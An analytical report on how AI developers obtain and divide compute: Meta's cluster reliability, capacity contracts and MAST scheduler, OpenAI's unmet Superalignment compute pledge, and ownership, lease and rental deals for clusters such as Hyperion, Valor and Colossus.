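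The Llama 3 and Prometheus figures are close, but they may not be comparable and may understate Meta's progress over the two years. The Llama 3 run used "up to" 16,384 chips, and if it used fewer for part of the 54 days, its true average was lower than 45,600. The Prometheus chips are also newer, and each does more than twice as much arithmetic in an hour as an H100, so the same number of GPU-hours now represents much more training. They are also harder to keep running, because fast internal links join them in groups of 72, compared with eight in an H100 server.

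The definition of an interruption may have changed as well. During the Llama 3 run, a single chip failure could force the whole job to restart. On Prometheus, Meta keeps eight of every 72 GPUs as running spares, according to ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов*, a Russian report based on The Register's coverage. A fault affects one copy of the model while the others keep running, so an interruption disrupts training much less than before. It also isn't clear whether Meta's GPU-hours include the spares, which are 11% of the chips.

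ServerNews also reports that interruptions fell over a year from about 1,000 to about 11 a day per 8,000 GPUs. Eleven a day is about 17,500 GPU-hours between interruptions, well below Meta's 47,000. The two figures conflict as they stand, but they may be based on different periods or types of event.

Meta's production clusters recovered from failures faster than its research clusters, but their hardware was not unusually dependable. Hardware failed less often during the Llama 3 run than on the research cluster RSC-1, but more often than on RSC-2. The Llama 3 run was interrupted every 167 minutes on average and still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, so each interruption took up less than 17 minutes on average, including time spent saving checkpoints. Kokolis and colleagues' assumptions for RSC imply a loss of 35 minutes per failure, not counting time spent saving checkpoints.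 Only three interruptions in 54 days needed significant work by engineers, and automated systems handled the rest.

Prometheus shows why this matters at a larger scale. Meta reports more than 85% goodput (roughly, the share of a cluster's capacity that produces useful training) for pretraining Muse Wonder, and more than 90% for reinforcement learning, a later phase in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. At the improved rate of one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours, a job on 100,000 chips would be interrupted every 28 minutes, and a job on a million chips about every three minutes. Lee and colleagues write that the million GPUs will work "in lockstep". A full restart of a 100,000-GPU job has taken Meta up to ten minutes, so the million GPUs can work that way in one job only if most of them can continue while a few recover.

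### Whether the distinction still holds

Prometheus is a production cluster in most of the senses Meta has used. It is on a site that used to handle web traffic, and Meta is adapting its company-wide software, including MAST, to run jobs across it. Meta also says the cluster will support AI features across its products. But Meta trained frontier models on the first phase and is expanding the cluster with the next ones in mind.

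It is less like a production site than its predecessors in one respect, because its tents have no backup diesel generators. Data Centre Magazine (2026) reports that Meta put speed ahead of the usual redundancy. A training job that loses power goes back to its last checkpoint, whereas users may notice at once if a site serving Instagram loses power. Meta has kept the production software here but dropped some of the physical protection, which suggests that the site's main job is not to serve users.

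Researchers also use production clusters. In another post from June 2024, Meta (2024) described a training fleet of dozens of clusters that ran thousands of jobs a day for hundreds of teams. The jobs ranged from one GPU for a couple of minutes to thousands of servers, much the same mix as on RSC. For the two 24,576-chip clusters, Meta helped develop a storage system that immediately sends a researcher's code changes to every server, so that people can debug a job while it runs on thousands of chips. Li and colleagues ran many of their experiments on a production testbed, where their time was limited because they shared it with other users. They ran the rest on a separate research cluster with 64 H100s.

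The distinction is still useful for describing which software schedules the jobs on a Meta cluster and which engineers fix the machines, but it is a poor guide to what the cluster is for. Meta's accounts also don't show how Google, Microsoft or OpenAI divide their machines.

SpaceX's rentals show that a cluster's purpose can change quickly. The GPUs were originally for training xAI's own models, and the customers now include Google as well as Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Meta follows SpaceX's playbook and builds a cloud business*. The same article cites a Bloomberg report that Meta also plans to sell its spare compute to outside customers. Another developer could then use chips that Meta bought to train Muse, while Meta still owned them and kept them in the same racks.

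## How a company divides its own compute among teams

When a company owns and runs its own chips, its teams compete for allocation, the right to decide whose job runs. Meta allocates compute in two stages. Each quarter, people decide how much hardware each product will get. Software then selects, minute by minute, which waiting jobs to start and which running jobs to stop.

### From forecast to capacity contract

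Three groups take part in the first stage at Meta, according to *Meta Capacity Planning for AI Training Hardware*, an engineering post written when the company's Threads app had just over 175 million monthly users. "Products" are apps such as Facebook and Instagram. "Platforms" are the internal services that the apps rely on, such as computing and storage. The infrastructure capacity team buys the hardware and runs the process.

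That team used to forecast growth for the whole company. It could calculate what a platform cost to run, but not how much of the cost each product was responsible for. Then demand jumped during the pandemic, budgets tightened, and GPUs became the scarcest hardware Meta used. Meta handed the forecasting to the products and put a price on what they asked for. The cycle now runs as follows:

1. Each product group forecasts the hardware it will need, quarter by quarter, for the next five years.
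2. The platforms state what it takes to deliver each unit of capacity and what they charge for it. They also track which product is behind each piece of usage.
3. The infrastructure team combines the requests into a quarterly plan that fits the budget and the available power, floor space and hardware.
4. Company leaders review the plan and decide the trade-offs by expected return on investment.
5. The infrastructure team orders the servers and brings them online, and the platforms start supplying capacity and metering its use.

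After the review, each product receives a capacity contract, which commits a specified amount of resources to it for a specified period. The amount may be less than the product's team requested. The contract is not legally enforceable, since both parties are part of Meta, but the company's software is designed to allocate resources according to it.

Meta records more than the number of chips a team will get. A large job needs connected chips, so Meta also records a "max gang size", the largest number of accelerators that one job can use together. It records the type of chip, since the fleet mixes Nvidia, AMD and Meta's own designs, and the storage, logging and data preparation that go with each quantity of chips. Few product managers could work all this out themselves, so the platforms supply calculators that convert familiar units into amounts of hardware.

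Meta planned to replace contracts for capacity anywhere in the world with contracts for particular regions, so that it could put the chips, data and supporting services in the same place. It also described an internal portal where teams could "buy, sell, exchange, replace, and view their capacity". Much of this part of the post is in the future tense, so it may describe plans more than working systems.

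Meta uses Threads to illustrate the cycle. When planning opens, the Threads team specifies which accelerators it wants, how many, for how long, and with what supporting services. Most teams accept the default settings for their chosen chip. The team then locks its plan and submits it to leadership, and the approved plan becomes Threads' capacity contract. Meta orders and installs the racks, then assigns accelerators and services to Threads in a suitable region. When a Threads engineer submits a training job, they choose a budget, and Meta counts the job's usage against it.

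Threads also shows what a forecast can miss. According to *Meta's Hyperscale Infrastructure*, an overview of the company's systems, a small team built the app in five months, and the infrastructure teams had two days' notice to prepare for its launch. It reached 100 million users in five days. This sudden demand came from launching an app rather than training a model, but no five-year forecast would have included either. A team may also get chips that it turns out not to need that week. The second stage of allocation has to handle both unexpected demand and unneeded chips.

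### How MAST turns quotas into running jobs

MAST, the scheduler that handled Llama 3's jobs, works at three levels. A global scheduler keeps one queue of waiting jobs for the whole company, regional schedulers look for machines to run them on, and cluster managers start the jobs and monitor them. Choudhury and colleagues, who built the system, report that it schedules tens of thousands of training workloads a day on roughly 100,000 GPUs. (A workload is a group of related jobs, such as the training itself and the preparation of its data.) The median GPU workload uses 16 GPUs, but the largest uses tens of thousands.

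MAST's global scheduler decides the order in which jobs run. Each team has a quota of GPUs and CPUs and one of seven priority levels, which people assign by hand for business reasons. A job that fits within its team's quota gets the team's priority, while one that would exceed the quota gets the lowest priority. That job can still run on spare chips, but MAST may interrupt it when more important work arrives.

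If two waiting jobs have the same priority, the one with more credit goes first:

credit = age weight × waiting time (up to a cap) + fairness weight × (1 − team's recent use ÷ all teams' recent use)

A team responsible for 40% of recent use would score 0.6 on the fairness term, and one responsible for 5% would score 0.95. Under Slurm, on the research clusters, a job that has waited long enough may move ahead of a more favoured one. MAST compares priorities first, so no amount of waiting will move a job ahead of one with a higher priority. The priority levels that people assign therefore strongly affect which jobs run first. Only 3% of workloads are at the top level, and 54% are at the fourth.

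The regional schedulers then compete for the job at the front of the queue. Each scheduler whose region has the right data and the right kind of chip plans where to place the job and scores its plan. Plans that don't stop any running jobs score highest. Other plans score higher if they stop fewer jobs, and if those jobs have low priority and have been running for a long time. The winning region's cluster managers then stop any jobs the plan replaces and start the new one.

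Searching every region takes longer than sending a job to the one that seems least busy, but it serves urgent jobs much better. In a simulation by Choudhury and colleagues that replayed eight hours of real jobs, MAST missed its service targets for fewer than 1.3% of workloads. A simpler scheduler, which chose the region with the lowest demand relative to supply, missed them for up to half of the high-priority workloads at busy times. An urgent job often needs a region where a less important job can be stopped, and that may not be the region with the shortest queue.

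#### The fall from 2.63 to 0.98

Before MAST, users chose a region themselves, then uploaded their data and ran their jobs there. Some regions had long queues while others had idle GPUs. In the worst region, high-priority jobs alone needed 2.63 times as many GPU-hours as the region could supply.

In 2022, Meta automated data placement with a program called Tetris, which copies data to regions with suitable chips. In the worst region, the ratio of high-priority GPU demand to GPU supply fell to 0.98. The ratio's standard deviation across regions fell from 0.76 to 0.30. The copies increased storage use by around 75% to 125%, but the engineers considered this worthwhile because GPUs cost so much more than storage.

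This before-and-after comparison covers only high-priority work, and adding chips to an overloaded region would also have lowered the ratio. Choudhury and colleagues write that total demand for GPUs still consistently exceeded supply. MAST shifted the shortage from Meta's high-priority jobs to its lower-priority ones.

Low-priority jobs keep the chips busy. MAST has assigned an average of 98% of available GPU time to jobs, compared with 83% to 85% on Meta's research clusters. A team that exceeds its quota gets compute that would otherwise sit idle, but can't rely on getting it. Jobs within quota consistently start after a short wait, while the wait for jobs over quota is sometimes erratic. On average, each workload is preempted once, but low-priority workloads may be preempted several times.

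MAST can't enlarge the pool of machines it works with. A separate system divides machines between AI training and Meta's other services, using sizes that administrators set, and MAST's decisions don't affect that division. Even if the queue of training jobs grows, a person has to change those sizes before training gets more machines.

### Ten thousand chips and three teams

In an invented example of how the two stages fit together, a company has 10,000 identical chips in one region, and its leaders have divided all of them among three teams. Priority levels run from 1 (highest) to 7 (lowest).

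| Team | Priority level | Quota | Chips in use within quota | Chips in use beyond quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | 1 | 5,000 | 3,500 | 0 |
| Ad ranking | 2 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Research | 4 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 |

The frontier team is between large runs and has left 1,500 chips idle. The research team has used up its quota and is running two more experiments on the idle chips. One has used 500 chips for nine hours, and the other started half an hour ago on 1,000. Both are at level 7 because they are over quota.

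The frontier team now submits a 1,000-chip job. This would bring its total to 4,500, which is within its quota, so the job enters the queue at level 1. No chips are free, so the regional scheduler looks through the running jobs for ones to interrupt, starting with the lowest priority and, within that, the longest-running. It selects the 500-chip experiment first, then adds the 1,000-chip one because 500 chips aren't enough. It then checks whether interrupting fewer jobs would free enough chips, starting with the largest, and the 1,000-chip experiment is enough by itself.

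The larger of the two experiments stops, even though it is newer, and the smaller one continues. The cluster manager saves a checkpoint, and the stopped experiment goes back to the queue at level 7.

| Decision | Who or what made it |
|---|---|
| The frontier team gets 5,000 chips and research 2,000 | Executives, in the quarterly review |
| Frontier work outranks research | Managers, who set the priority levels by hand |
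| Research runs two experiments beyond its quota | The research team |
| The frontier job goes to the front of the queue | The global scheduler |
| The 1,000-chip experiment stops and the 500-chip one continues | The regional scheduler |

The executives had already decided that the frontier team could reclaim those chips whenever it wanted. The scheduler only determined which of two over-quota jobs to stop, and it stopped the researcher's experiment.

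Quotas also apply to the company's most important team. If its job had needed 2,000 chips, the team's total would have reached 5,500, which is over its quota, so the job would have dropped to level 7 and waited. The team could have made the job smaller, cancelled another of its jobs, or asked for a larger quota.

If the executives raise the frontier team's quota to 6,500 chips at the next review and cut the research team's to 500, the same 2,000-chip job moves to the front of the queue without any change to the scheduler's code. The research team then has only 500 protected chips, and anything it runs beyond those is at risk of being interrupted.

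### Who decides at Meta

Meta's compute is divided mainly between generative AI and its established business, which uses AI heavily to rank posts and choose advertisements. On its earnings call for the first quarter of 2025, quoted by the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, Meta told investors that capital spending was growing for both purposes, "with the majority of overall CapEx supporting the core". The core is the established business, which was also paying for the training clusters Meta was building, some of the largest in the world.

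In January 2026, Mark Zuckerberg put long-term compute planning under a new organisation called Meta Compute. CNA's *Meta to establish 'Meta Compute' initiative to build gigawatt-scale capacity* reports that Meta aims to build tens of gigawatts of computing infrastructure this decade and hundreds more later. Prometheus, Meta's largest cluster so far, is planned at about one gigawatt.

Meta put two people in charge of its computing infrastructure. Santosh Janardhan, its head of infrastructure, stayed in charge of technical architecture, software, chip designs and data centres. Daniel Gross, who co-founded the AI company Safe Superintelligence before joining Meta in 2025, led a new group for long-term strategy. According to Fortune (2026), this group would work out how much computing power Meta would need years ahead, where to build it, and how to secure scarce chips and energy. Dina Powell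 McCormick, Meta's new president and vice chair, would work with governments to finance and build data centres.

*How Meta Is Reshaping Its Organization for an AI Computing Blitz*, Mann's article on The Information's updated chart of Meta's organisation, shows that both co-heads report directly to Zuckerberg. That leaves few people between the chief executive and the supply of chips. The co-heads' duties also match two stages of the planning cycle. Gross's group estimates how much computing capacity Meta will need and what it is worth to the business, while the infrastructure organisation builds and runs it. Meta hasn't named the leaders who review each quarterly plan, so it isn't clear who would settle a dispute between, say, the advertising and frontier teams, though the decision would presumably go to Zuckerberg if they could not agree.

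The arrangement has already changed. On 11 November 2026, Janardhan told staff that he was stepping down as head of infrastructure and would leave Meta early in 2027, according to News India Times' *Meta's Long-Time Head Of Infrastructure, Engineering Santosh Janardhan To Depart In 2027* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report and the full memo. Dave Brown will take over the infrastructure organisation. He joined Meta this year after nearly two decades at Amazon's cloud business, where he oversaw computing and machine-learning services. Janardhan will stay through the first quarter to help with the handover and serve as chief technology officer of Meta Compute, advising on technical construction. He didn't say in the memo who will succeed him as co-head of Meta Compute.

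Brown's background may affect how Meta allocates compute. He sold computing to outside customers at Amazon, and Meta already treats its own products somewhat like customers in its planning cycle, with prices, metered usage and promised amounts of compute. Janardhan wrote that the next phase would focus on making product teams faster.

### How FAIR fared

Meta set up its Fundamental AI Research lab (FAIR) more than a decade ago for long-term work. FAIR's researchers have had to compete for chips with one another and with the rest of the company. McKay's *Meta AI's Internal Struggle Over Resources and Talent Retention* summarises a report by The Information that teams within FAIR clashed over limited compute as Meta rushed to build its own language models, and that the resentment led some researchers to leave. R&D World reports that people familiar with Meta later told CNBC that FAIR and the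 product-oriented AI teams were competing for computing resources.

FAIR's standing within Meta seemed to decline over 2025. In April, after its head, Joelle Pineau, announced her departure, some insiders told Fortune that the lab was "dying a slow death", while Meta called it "a new beginning" (Goldman, 2025, *Meta's AI research lab is 'dying a slow death,' some insiders say*). In August, Meta split its AI organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, into four groups: TBD Lab, which took over the large language models; FAIR; a products group; and MSL Infra, which would look after the AI infrastructure (Griffin, *Meta splits AI group into four parts in pursuit of superintelligence*).

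Two months later, Meta cut about 600 jobs from this organisation. Axios' *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* (2025) reports that the cuts affected FAIR, the product teams and the infrastructure unit, while TBD Lab kept hiring. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote to staff that with smaller teams "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision".

These accounts rest largely on unnamed insiders and internal memos, though several agree. They are good evidence that Meta favoured its frontier team when assigning staff, but weaker evidence that it did so when assigning chips. The October cuts also hit the product and infrastructure teams, so Meta was not singling out research, and a lab that lost staff but kept its compute quota would have had more compute per researcher.

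Meta's two research clusters had their own queues, which gave researchers some protection from the rest of the company's demand for compute. But measured by peak speed, the A100s in both clusters together equal only about 7,500 H100s. The cluster in the five emptied data centres had about 17 times that many H100s. FAIR's researchers may have had time on newer machines too, but the clusters designed for research had become a small part of the compute Meta owned.

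Meta's planning cycle may also put a lab like FAIR at a disadvantage. An advertising team can estimate what another thousand chips would earn and base a forecast on last year's growth. A research team often can't say what it will be working on in two years, let alone estimate the return. If leaders judge every request by return on investment, long-term research will tend to get a small quota and depend on spare capacity, which it loses whenever other teams are busy. A lab in that position needs an executive who will reserve compute for it regardless of the forecast.

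### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI publicly promised to reserve part of its compute for a new Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort.

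"Secured to date" appears to fix the amount at 20% of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, including chips it had arranged to get but not yet received. If OpenAI had 100 units then, it promised the team 20, which would be only 2% of its compute if the total later grew to 1,000. The announcement also didn't specify how much the team would get in each of the four years, so OpenAI could have delivered almost nothing at first and still intended to keep its promise.

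Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after forming it. Leike wrote on X that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Later that month, Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised share, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team. These sources said OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs, even though the team's total use never came close to 20%. One source said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%, or whether the compute would come evenly over the four years or mostly at the end.

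OpenAI replied that summer in its answer to US senators who had asked about its safety work. It described the pledge as at least 20% of its computing resources for safety over several years, and said the pledge had always been meant for safety efforts across the company, not for one team. Sam Altman, its chief executive, made the same point on X.

The original announcement gives this reading some support, since OpenAI said in it that it expected many teams to contribute to the problem. But OpenAI introduced the team and the 20% in the same sentence, and the announcement was about controlling superintelligent systems, which is much narrower than safety in general. Under the broader definition, OpenAI could count work it would have had to do anyway, such as testing products before release. It has not published figures that would let outsiders check either version.

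A capacity contract like Meta's would have settled most of this in advance. It specifies the type of chip, the number and the period, and MAST checks each job against the team's quota, so no one has to approve it. The Superalignment team had a percentage of an undisclosed total and, according to Fortune, had to ask executives for the chips. The leaders who approve a contract can still cut it at the next review, but the team and anyone it complained to would at least have known what it was owed.

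OpenAI's allocation still appeared to depend heavily on senior people in 2025. Greg Brockman, its president, described the process to the podcaster Matthew Berman that October. Altman and Fidji Simo, who ran the applications business, settled the split between research and products, and the chief scientist and the head of research divided the research share. A small team then moved GPUs from projects that were winding down to ones that needed more. Brockman called deciding who gets GPUs "pain and suffering". Google and Anthropic have said less publicly about how they allocate compute among their teams.

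## Owning, leasing and renting a cluster

When a developer uses another company's chips, a contract is often all that entitles it to use them, and the terms determine for how long. A capacity contract between two teams at Meta, by comparison, would not be enforceable in court. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic use other companies' chips for nearly all of their compute. Meta does so for a growing share of its compute.

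### Layers that can have different owners

A cluster needs land with a supply of power, from the grid or from generators on the site. It also needs a building with cooling, and chips with the servers and network that connect them. The operator of the cluster may own none of these. The chips may also be collateral for a loan, in which case the lender doesn't own them but can seize and sell them if the borrower stops paying.

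Investors have a reason to split these layers, because a building can last for decades while a generation of chips earns good money for only a few years. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares this year's loans for AI hardware and finds that equipment loans guaranteed by the borrower run for about four and a half years.

The common arrangements divide the layers roughly as follows, though contracts vary. A special-purpose company is one that investors set up to hold specific assets and the debt on them.

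| Arrangement | Who owns the chips | Who runs them | Who can refuse service | On expiry or default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-built | The developer | The developer | The power supplier, or a lender after a default | No lease to expire; a secured lender may take the chips |
| Own chips in a leased building | The developer | The developer or the landlord's staff | The building's owner | The developer renews or moves its chips out |
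| Joint venture that owns the building | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | The venture, as far as the lease allows | The venture keeps the building and may have a claim on the developer |
| Special-purpose company that owns the chips | The company | The developer | The company, after a missed payment | The company takes the chips back to lease or sell |
| Cloud rental | The cloud company, or a lessor behind it | The cloud company | The cloud company | The cloud company gives the chips to another customer |

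### Chips in someone else's building

Meta has its own chips in the space it rents near Prometheus, but it depends on the landlord for power and cooling. If the landlord ended the lease, Meta would keep the chips but need somewhere else to run them.

Anthropic, which has mostly rented finished cloud capacity, is moving towards the same arrangement. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, partners provide the land, power and day-to-day operation while Anthropic leases the chips itself. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* explains that this lets the company commit to data-centre space and hardware separately. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report on a draft of Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, puts the hardware leases connected with the chip company Broadcom at about $161.2 billion. Neither side can cancel these leases unless the other defaults, so although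 Anthropic won't own the chips, the lessor can't take them back to supply a better customer.

Hyperion, Meta's campus in Louisiana, is a joint venture. Under terms Meta announced in October 2025, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. The partners share development costs of about $27 billion in the same proportion. That money pays for the buildings and their long-lived power, cooling and network equipment. Meta manages the construction and leases the whole campus from the venture.

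The first term of the lease is only four years, with options to extend, so Meta can leave long before the buildings wear out. To protect the investors, Meta gave the venture a residual value guarantee covering the first sixteen years of operation. If Meta leaves and the campus is then worth less than an agreed amount, Meta may have to make up the difference, up to a cap. Meta avoids taking on most of the debt directly, but it still carries much of the risk that nobody else will want the campus.

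Blue Owl's investors therefore hold most of the title to Hyperion but have very little control over it. They can't evict Meta while it pays its rent, and Meta also manages the property. Epoch AI gives Hyperion as an example of compute that it credits to one company even though others will own part of it. But the partners' shared costs don't include servers, so Meta may well end up owning every chip on the campus.

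### A fund that owns the chips

Elon Musk's company xAI made the opposite split, running its own data centres in Memphis while a fund owned some of the chips. The investment firm Apollo (2026) announced in January that it had led a $3.5 billion financing for the fund, Valor Compute Infrastructure. The fund was buying $5.4 billion of equipment, including Nvidia's GB200 chips, and leasing it to an xAI subsidiary to train the company's Grok models. Nvidia had also invested in the fund.

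The deal is a triple net lease, in which the tenant pays for maintenance, insurance and taxes on top of the rent. The fund doesn't need engineers, and its power over the chips matters only if the tenant stops paying rent.

CNA's *Apollo, xAI near $3.4 billion deal to fund AI chips* describes Apollo's $3.5 billion as a loan. The loan covered about 65% of the chip purchase, and if the fund's investors put in the rest, they had $1.9 billion at stake. If xAI had stopped paying soon afterwards, the fund could have reclaimed the chips and sold them. A sale at $4 billion would have repaid the lenders in full and left the investors with $0.5 billion. At $3 billion, the investors would have lost all their money and the lenders would have lost $0.5 billion. Apollo calls the deal "downside-protected" partly because the investors' money absorbs losses before the lenders' does.

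SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. JBizNews' *Musk Ally Gracias Poised for $100 Billion SpaceX Windfall*, citing SpaceX's prospectus, reports that xAI signed three equipment leases with Valor between October 2025 and April 2026, with payments of nearly $20 billion, and that SpaceX has guaranteed them. Reuters' *SpaceX reveals Musk company links, from Cybertrucks and jets to stock investments* gives the same total. If the xAI subsidiary missed a payment, Valor could now pursue SpaceX for the money as well as reclaim the chips.

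SpaceX has since agreed to a much bigger lease, worth up to $51.3 billion. According to Cape Fear Advisors, it must first put in 15% in its own cash. The firm also shows how much interest rates depend on who is paying. Lenders charged 7% on a loan backed by a contract with Meta and 8.28% on one backed by SpaceX's credit. Fermi, a developer that secured its loans on turbines and other equipment, paid between 12.3% and 16.9%.

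The 7% loan went to CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips. It borrowed $8.5 billion against its contract with Meta. With some exceptions, the lenders have no claim on the rest of CoreWeave if it defaults, so they are relying on Meta to keep paying rent. CoreWeave owns and runs the machines, but it could borrow this cheaply because Meta is the tenant.

### Renting from a cloud company

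Project Rainier, in Indiana, is a straightforward cloud rental. Amazon designed, owns and runs its Trainium2 chips, and Anthropic uses them. Epoch AI estimates that the campus had around 500,000 H100e at the end of 2025, perhaps half of what Anthropic was using. If the arrangement ended, Anthropic could take its models and data but none of the machines. Amazon would need another customer willing to adapt its software to Trainium, which would be harder than renting out the same number of Nvidia chips.

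Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, according to the public filing covered in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The sum covers all of Anthropic's use of Amazon's cloud, not just Rainier.

OpenAI's main suppliers of computing power are Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Much of what Oracle supplies is part of Stargate, a $500 billion building programme. According to CNA, OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX expect to share the cost. At the first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe put up the buildings. Oracle leases them, installs Nvidia chips and runs the chips as a cloud, which OpenAI rents.

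OpenAI could pay every bill on time and still lose service because of a dispute between Oracle and Crusoe. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would be left with the chips and would still owe rent on the buildings. OpenAI neither owns nor controls the Abilene site, although Stargate exists because of OpenAI and is often described as its infrastructure.

### How SpaceX came to rent Colossus to a competitor

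In May 2026, Musk's company rented Anthropic a whole data centre, three months after he called Anthropic's models "misanthropic and evil" on X.

Both sides had practical reasons. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter, according to Epoch AI, and its subscribers kept running into usage limits. SpaceX had struggled to link Colossus 1 to its other sites, as Constantin reported, and was moving its own training to Colossus 2. It also needed income. Its AI business lost $2.5 billion in the first quarter on revenue of $818 million, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*.

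On 6 May, SpaceX and Anthropic announced that Anthropic would use all of Colossus 1, with more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips, by the end of the month. Anthropic immediately doubled some of its usage limits. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that the chips would mainly run Claude for subscribers. Colossus 1, which xAI had built for training, therefore became largely an inference site.

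SpaceX disclosed the price on 20 May in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Under the clause quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity in Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, with a reduced fee in May and June while it came online. Either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. SpaceX described the deal as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity" and expected to sign more like it. It also mentioned in the prospectus that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2, so the two competitors were about to share a site.

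The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, asked SpaceX why it had not filed the agreements themselves. A company has to file a contract on which its business is "substantially dependent". According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX answered on 1 June that it didn't depend on this one, since either side could leave at short notice and the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because capacity was so scarce. Musk had written a few days earlier that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's".

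By the final prospectus of 12 June, the deal covered about 325,000 chips, and neither side could give notice for the first three months. It has since grown. Anthropic's public filing of 26 October gives a ceiling of $120.5 billion, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, which Anthropic expects in December. There are now at least two agreements, one that can't be cancelled before January 2027 and another that can't be cancelled before March. After that, the 90-day notice period applies as before, so SpaceX could have the first part of its capacity back in April 2027 and the rest by about the end of June.

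According to a supposed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and financial analysts that circulated on X on 11 November, Anthropic's compute contract with SpaceX would not continue past the middle of 2027. Neither company confirmed this, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite.

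SpaceX has other tenants. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*, reports that the AI developer Reflection AI will pay SpaceX $150 million a month through 2029, and Google also rents from SpaceX.

SpaceX may not own all the chips that Anthropic rents from it. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* describes them as SpaceX's own, but Anthropic's share of Colossus 2 consists of GB200s, and the Valor fund owns GB200s that it leases to xAI. If any of these are the same machines, investors own them and lease them to SpaceX, which runs them and rents them to Anthropic. Anthropic could then lose access to them if SpaceX defaulted.

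### What an hour on Colossus costs

Epoch AI put the rental at up to $15 billion a year and Colossus 1 at about 300,000 H100e. A year has 8,760 hours, so:

$15 billion ÷ (300,000 × 8,760) ≈ $5.70 per H100e-hour

This estimate is too high because the payment also covers part of Colossus 2. The June prospectus lists about 325,000 chips across both sites, about 105,000 more than the first announcement gave for Colossus 1. If the additional chips are all GB200s, each worth about 2.5 H100e, they add roughly 260,000 H100e. That brings the total to about 560,000 H100e and lowers the price to around $3.

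The $3 fee covers the building, power, storage, networking and staff as well as the chips, and Anthropic pays it whether or not the chips are busy. The $3 figure is based on all the extra chips being GB200s, so the true price is higher if some are older.

OpenAI seems to have paid less in 2025. It reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute that year, while its capacity grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100e. That is about $2 per H100e per hour, depending on when the chips arrived. Rental prices have since risen by about 30%, which would explain part of the difference. Anthropic probably paid the rest of the difference to get chips quickly. It got more than 200,000 working chips within a month, and it could return them within a year.

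The calculation applies only to the June terms. The monthly fee in the October filing is two and a half times as high, for capacity that is still being delivered.

### Meta as tenant and possible landlord

Meta signed large cloud deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave starting in late 2025. Epoch AI expects Meta to use much more compute than it owns as these deals take effect. The CoreWeave deal appears to be firm, since lenders accepted the contract as the main support for an $8.5 billion loan to CoreWeave.

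Meta's move in the other direction is less certain. Bloomberg reported that Meta plans to sell spare compute, but named no customers or terms. Earlier this year Epoch AI noted that Meta, unlike Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had no cloud division. Meta can preempt its own teams' jobs on spare chips at any time, but an outside customer would expect a contract that rules this out, or a large discount for accepting it. Meta's frontier team also couldn't reclaim chips rented out on firm terms when it was busy.

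A company can have reason to rent and sell computing capacity at the same time. It may need a large connected cluster in 2026, before its own building is ready, while also having older or scattered chips that don't suit its biggest jobs. SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 largely for that reason, and then signed up for tens of billions of dollars' worth of new chips.

### How much power a landlord has

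In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a report on three partnerships in which a cloud company had invested in an AI developer: Microsoft in OpenAI, Amazon in Anthropic, and Google in Anthropic. The staff found that the developers had to spend a large part of the money on their investor's cloud. Some of the agreements also gave the investor exclusive rights or a right to be consulted. The staff worried that such terms would make it expensive for a developer to switch clouds, and that the cloud companies could learn sensitive technical and business information about firms they compete with. The staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

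#### Exclusivity and first refusal

Microsoft had the strongest hold of the three, as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. That same month it gave up exclusivity over new capacity in return for a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could go elsewhere if Microsoft chose not to supply it. In October 2025, as part of a wider restructuring, Microsoft gave up this right too, and OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

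OpenAI has since signed up with Amazon as well, and Amazon now offers OpenAI's models on its own cloud. Microsoft can therefore no longer keep OpenAI away from other suppliers, but OpenAI still has an enormous bill to pay Microsoft, even if it also buys elsewhere.

#### Minimum spending and termination

Anthropic's contracts have moved in the same direction. The figures for Google, Amazon and Microsoft come from the draft prospectus that Reuters saw, and the SpaceX figures come from the public filing. The yearly averages are simple divisions, and actual payments may be uneven.

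| Supplier | Commitment | Period | Average per year | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $111.1 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $15 billion | Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11 billion | Similar terms |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | $5 billion | Only if Microsoft commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
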